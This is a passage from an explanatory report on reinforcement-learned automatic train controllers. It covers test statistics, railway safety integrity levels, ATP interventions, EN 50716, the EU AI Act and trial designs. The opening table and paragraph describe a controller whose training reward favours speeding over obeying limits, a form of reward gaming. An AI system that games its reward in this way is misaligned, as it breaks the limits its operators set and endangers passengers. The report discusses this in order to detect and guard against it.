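| Unshielded run scored with the training reward | Scores higher than obeying | Usually scores lower | Can score higher or lower |
| Retraining with a large enough penalty | Speeding mostly stops | Small errors continue, or the train runs slower | Still misses new restrictions, or crawls everywhere |

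Several causes can be present at once. A controller that doesn't receive the speed limit as an input may also have a reward that favours speeding, and correcting the reward will then reveal the missing input. The tester therefore has to repeat the whole set of tests after each change, preferably with new speed restrictions, because a designer who keeps adjusting a controller to pass the same tests may fit it to them.

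### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the controller completes 50 test runs without a violation. If the true chance of a violation on each run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{50}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

At 95 per cent confidence, 50 runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 6 per cent. For larger tests, the upper bound after $n$ clean runs is close to $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and below 0.1 per cent about 3,000. A single violation in 50 runs raises the upper bound to 9.1 per cent.

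This bound holds only if the runs differ. With the noise off, a controller that starts from the same state in the same simulator drives the same way every time, so 50 repeats give no more information than one run. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If only five of the 50 runs include a temporary restriction, the violation rate on runs with one could still be as high as 45 per cent even if the test records no violations.

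Testing several controllers and keeping one that passes weakens the evidence further. A controller that breaks the limit on 2 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of passing a 50-run test. If a designer tests five such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 per cent. A controller chosen this way needs a fresh test before anyone relies on its record.

Railway protection equipment has to meet much stricter targets. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failure. The table gives the ranges from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom. The paper reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, the speed supervision in ATP is at SIL 4 and door control is at SIL 3. The last column shows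 how long a system would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate, at 95 per cent confidence, that it meets even the highest rate in each range.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
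| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

Fifty metro runs of 100 seconds each total 1.4 hours. With no violations, they show only that the violation rate is below about 2.2 per hour, roughly 200 million times the highest rate allowed at SIL 4. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 18 hours a day, could collect the hours needed for SIL 1 in under six months, but would need about 460 years for SIL 4.

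Lefebvre Renard and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80 to 99 per cent. The two kinds of figure are hard to compare directly. A controller that issues one command per second and gets 99 per cent right makes 36 mistakes an hour. Most of these may be harmless, but a few in a row on the approach to a speed restriction may be dangerous.

Simulation can supply the hours of testing. If a simple train simulator runs 10,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers, it can simulate 300 million hours of driving in 30 hours. But those hours aren't evidence that the simulator is right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it leaves out some condition, such as an unusual kind of brake fault, that would make the controller fail dangerously once every 1,000 hours. That possibility alone adds an expected $10^{-5}$ failures per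 hour, a thousand times the highest rate allowed at SIL 4, and running the same simulator for longer doesn't reduce that figure.

### What ATP interventions would cost

Tests of a practical size can show whether a learned controller would trigger ATP often enough to disrupt the service. The cost of each intervention depends mainly on how much speed the train loses. If the example train brakes and accelerates at 1.0 m/s², a drop of $\Delta v$ from a cruising speed $v$ costs

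$$\text{time lost} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{v}$$

A three-second brake application that slows the train from 20 to 17 m/s delays it by less than half a second. An emergency stop from 20 m/s delays it by 20 seconds, plus the time it stands still. If getting permission and restarting takes 30 seconds, the total delay is 50 seconds, more than sixteen times the punctuality allowance in Zhou's study. Getting back to 20 m/s also uses about 18.8 kWh.

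Other trains may then be late too. A metro with a train every 120 seconds and signals that need at least 90 seconds between trains has 30 seconds to spare. A 50-second delay to one train makes the next about 20 seconds late, and the one after that can run on time. On a line with only 10 seconds to spare, the same delay would make the next four trains late, by 100 seconds in total.

Passengers notice the change in acceleration more than the lost seconds. If ATP takes the train from full traction to full braking in one second, the acceleration changes at 2.0 m/s³, and standing passengers could fall. That rate is nearly seven times the threshold at which Zhou and colleagues begin to count discomfort.

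An intervention rate that seems low in a test can be unacceptable in service. A line with 300 trips a day and 20 runs between stations on each trip has 6,000 runs a day. One intervention per 100 runs would mean 60 a day. If each were an emergency stop, they would cause a total of 50 minutes of direct delay a day. One intervention could also lead to another, because it makes the train late, and a controller that speeds when late is more likely to cause another intervention at the next restriction.

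A reasonable target might be one intervention per 10,000 runs, or about four a week on this line. Demonstrating that takes about 30,000 runs without an intervention. One trial train making 400 runs a day would need 75 days, which is long but feasible.

### How railway standards treat learned software

Railways rely on a regulated development process for SIL 4 software instead of trying to demonstrate its safety by running it for 34,000 years. CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023), the current European railway software standard, acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software has no faults, so it regulates how engineers develop the software. They break the requirements down into components, trace each component back to a requirement, and check the work at every stage. The standard replaced EN 50128, and European countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw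 national standards that conflict with it.

Its tables rate techniques for each integrity level, from mandatory to not recommended. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are not recommended for software architecture at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation for or against them.

CENELEC gives four reasons for caution. The training data may leave out situations that later occur. Engineers can't analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of its behaviour their tests have covered. They also have difficulty validating that a function learned by statistical approximation is the one they intended. Finally, small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, because the software has learned correlations instead of causes.

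For ordinary safety software, engineers measure how many of the program's branches their tests have exercised. A neural network does much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test run can exercise nearly all its code and reveal almost nothing about how it would drive a train in other situations. Other conventional techniques work better for neural networks. The standard highly recommends boundary value analysis, which means testing at the extremes of each input. For a train controller, that could mean testing a speed restriction that begins just outside a station, or two restrictions so close together that the second determines when to brake for the first.

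The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds that deep learning models still have no standardised route to certification on railways, and attributes this to their non-deterministic behaviour and limited interpretability. Non-determinism seems the less serious problem for a train controller, because a network with fixed weights and no exploration noise gives the same command whenever it gets the same input. CENELEC's point about untested situations would still apply to such a network.

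The position is unlikely to change soon. CENELEC's draft amendment, *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June. It adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. The Estonian standards body's entry for the draft, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), explains that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are too immature to justify looser rules. The planned guidance will acknowledge that AI could be useful where safety doesn't depend on it.

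Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose three ways to build trust in the meantime: explanations that people can understand, robustness tests, and a defined range of operating conditions. The defined range is the most readily useful for a learned controller. Engineers could approve the controller for certain ranges of mass, gradient, brake delay and speed limit, and have a conventional controller take over outside them.

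One way to make a controller more robust is to limit how fast the network's output can change with its input. If the commanded acceleration can change by at most 0.2 m/s² for each m/s of measured speed, a speed error of 0.7 m/s can alter the command by no more than 0.14 m/s². This protects against erratic responses to small errors, but it doesn't show that the commands are right, since a network that commands full traction for every input would also meet the limit.

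### Why the learned controller stays outside train protection

The practical solution is to leave speed enforcement to conventional ATP and let the learned controller drive within the limits ATP enforces. If ATP reliably stops every dangerous overspeed, a speeding controller causes delays instead of accidents, and engineers can argue for a low integrity level for the driving software. They would have to justify that level in a safety analysis, because EN 50716 doesn't specify which level a given risk requires.

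The same division appears in work on driverless freight trains. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes conventional methods for certifying how the train reacts to an obstacle warning and when it switches to a more restricted mode. The learned part, which detects obstacles, needs an additional analysis of how often it will fail.

However, ATP's protection depends on the data it receives. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022), which represents railways that use the European Train Control System (ETCS), refers to a "core hazard" of exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), by the signalling suppliers' group UNISIG, divides the safety target for this hazard among the parts of the system. Because the hazard is defined by what ETCS has been told, a train can run through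 a temporary restriction at 20 m/s without any ETCS failure if a signaller forgot to enter the restriction. A learned controller that gets its limits from the same data will miss the restriction too, so keeping the two systems separate does not protect against errors in that data.

Driverless trains need software that does more than control speed. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from a European research project on automated trains, covers the module that drives the train, the module that responds to incidents, and the one that supplies their data. It finds that failures in these functions could lead to accidents with multiple deaths. Engineers therefore can't treat all driving software as harmless just because ATP exists, since ATP won't brake a train that is heading for a fallen tree but is within its permitted speed. The finding doesn't mean that a speeding controller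 would cause such an accident when ATP is working.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main obligations on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in a product that needs an independent safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026.

Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

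A learned ATO could fall on either side of that line. Its purpose is to drive punctually and efficiently, and an operator could argue that ATP prevents its mistakes from endangering anyone. A regulator could reply that the operator is relying on another system to make a dangerous failure harmless. The operator's argument seems fairly strong for a train with a driver on board and an independent ATP, but it is weaker for a driverless train, given R2DATO's findings.

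Even a high-risk classification would have limited direct effect on mainline rail, because the Act lists the EU's rail interoperability directive in Section B of Annex I, a group of laws to which most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe many railway uses as high-risk and therefore subject to strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. For trains under this directive, those requirements will apply through railway law. According to the European Commission's *Article 106* (2026), the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules under the directive that concern AI safety components.

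That obligation has applied since 27 July 2026. The rules that classify AI in products as high-risk will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The directive excludes metros, so a metro like the one in the example would fall mainly under national rules.

The July amendment also lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products. A country that does so must set up a framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. This could matter more for learned drivers in the next few years than the classification rules, because developers can't use simulation to answer the remaining questions about real brakes and track.

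### Learned driving in 2025 and 2026

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, such as in predicting when track circuits and points will need maintenance. That limit would allow a learned controller to drive under conventional ATP, but not to replace ATP.

Recent research on learned driving has relied on simulation. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 design and Janickas's 2026 freight controller both drove simulated trains. The controller that Sophia University announced in 2026 did too, although its simulator included slopes, changing speed limits and required arrival times. Idrovo and colleagues describe R2DATO's plans for trains with no staff on board and discuss reinforcement learning under future work.

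These studies therefore provide no evidence about how often a learned controller overspeeds in passenger service, and they do not settle whether any railway already runs one. A manufacturer or operator that uses such a controller could answer both questions from its own records, provided the train logs the controller's commands as well as the train's speed. On a train with a shield or ATP, a log of speed alone would show only that the protection worked.

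A cautious first trial would let the existing ATO drive while the learned controller receives the same inputs and records the commands it would have given. This puts no passengers at risk and tests the controller on real gradients and real sensor errors. However, it can't show how the learned controller would try to recover from its own mistakes, because the existing ATO keeps the train in situations that a good driver would reach. If the learned controller would have braked late, for example, the log would contain the wrong command, but the existing ATO would already have slowed the train.

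Only a trial in which the controller drives the train can show that. The trial could begin with empty trains at night, with ATP active and a driver ready to take over. From the start, it could include temporary speed restrictions and late departures. A trial with only punctual trains on a familiar line would leave out the conditions in which a learned controller gains the most from speeding.
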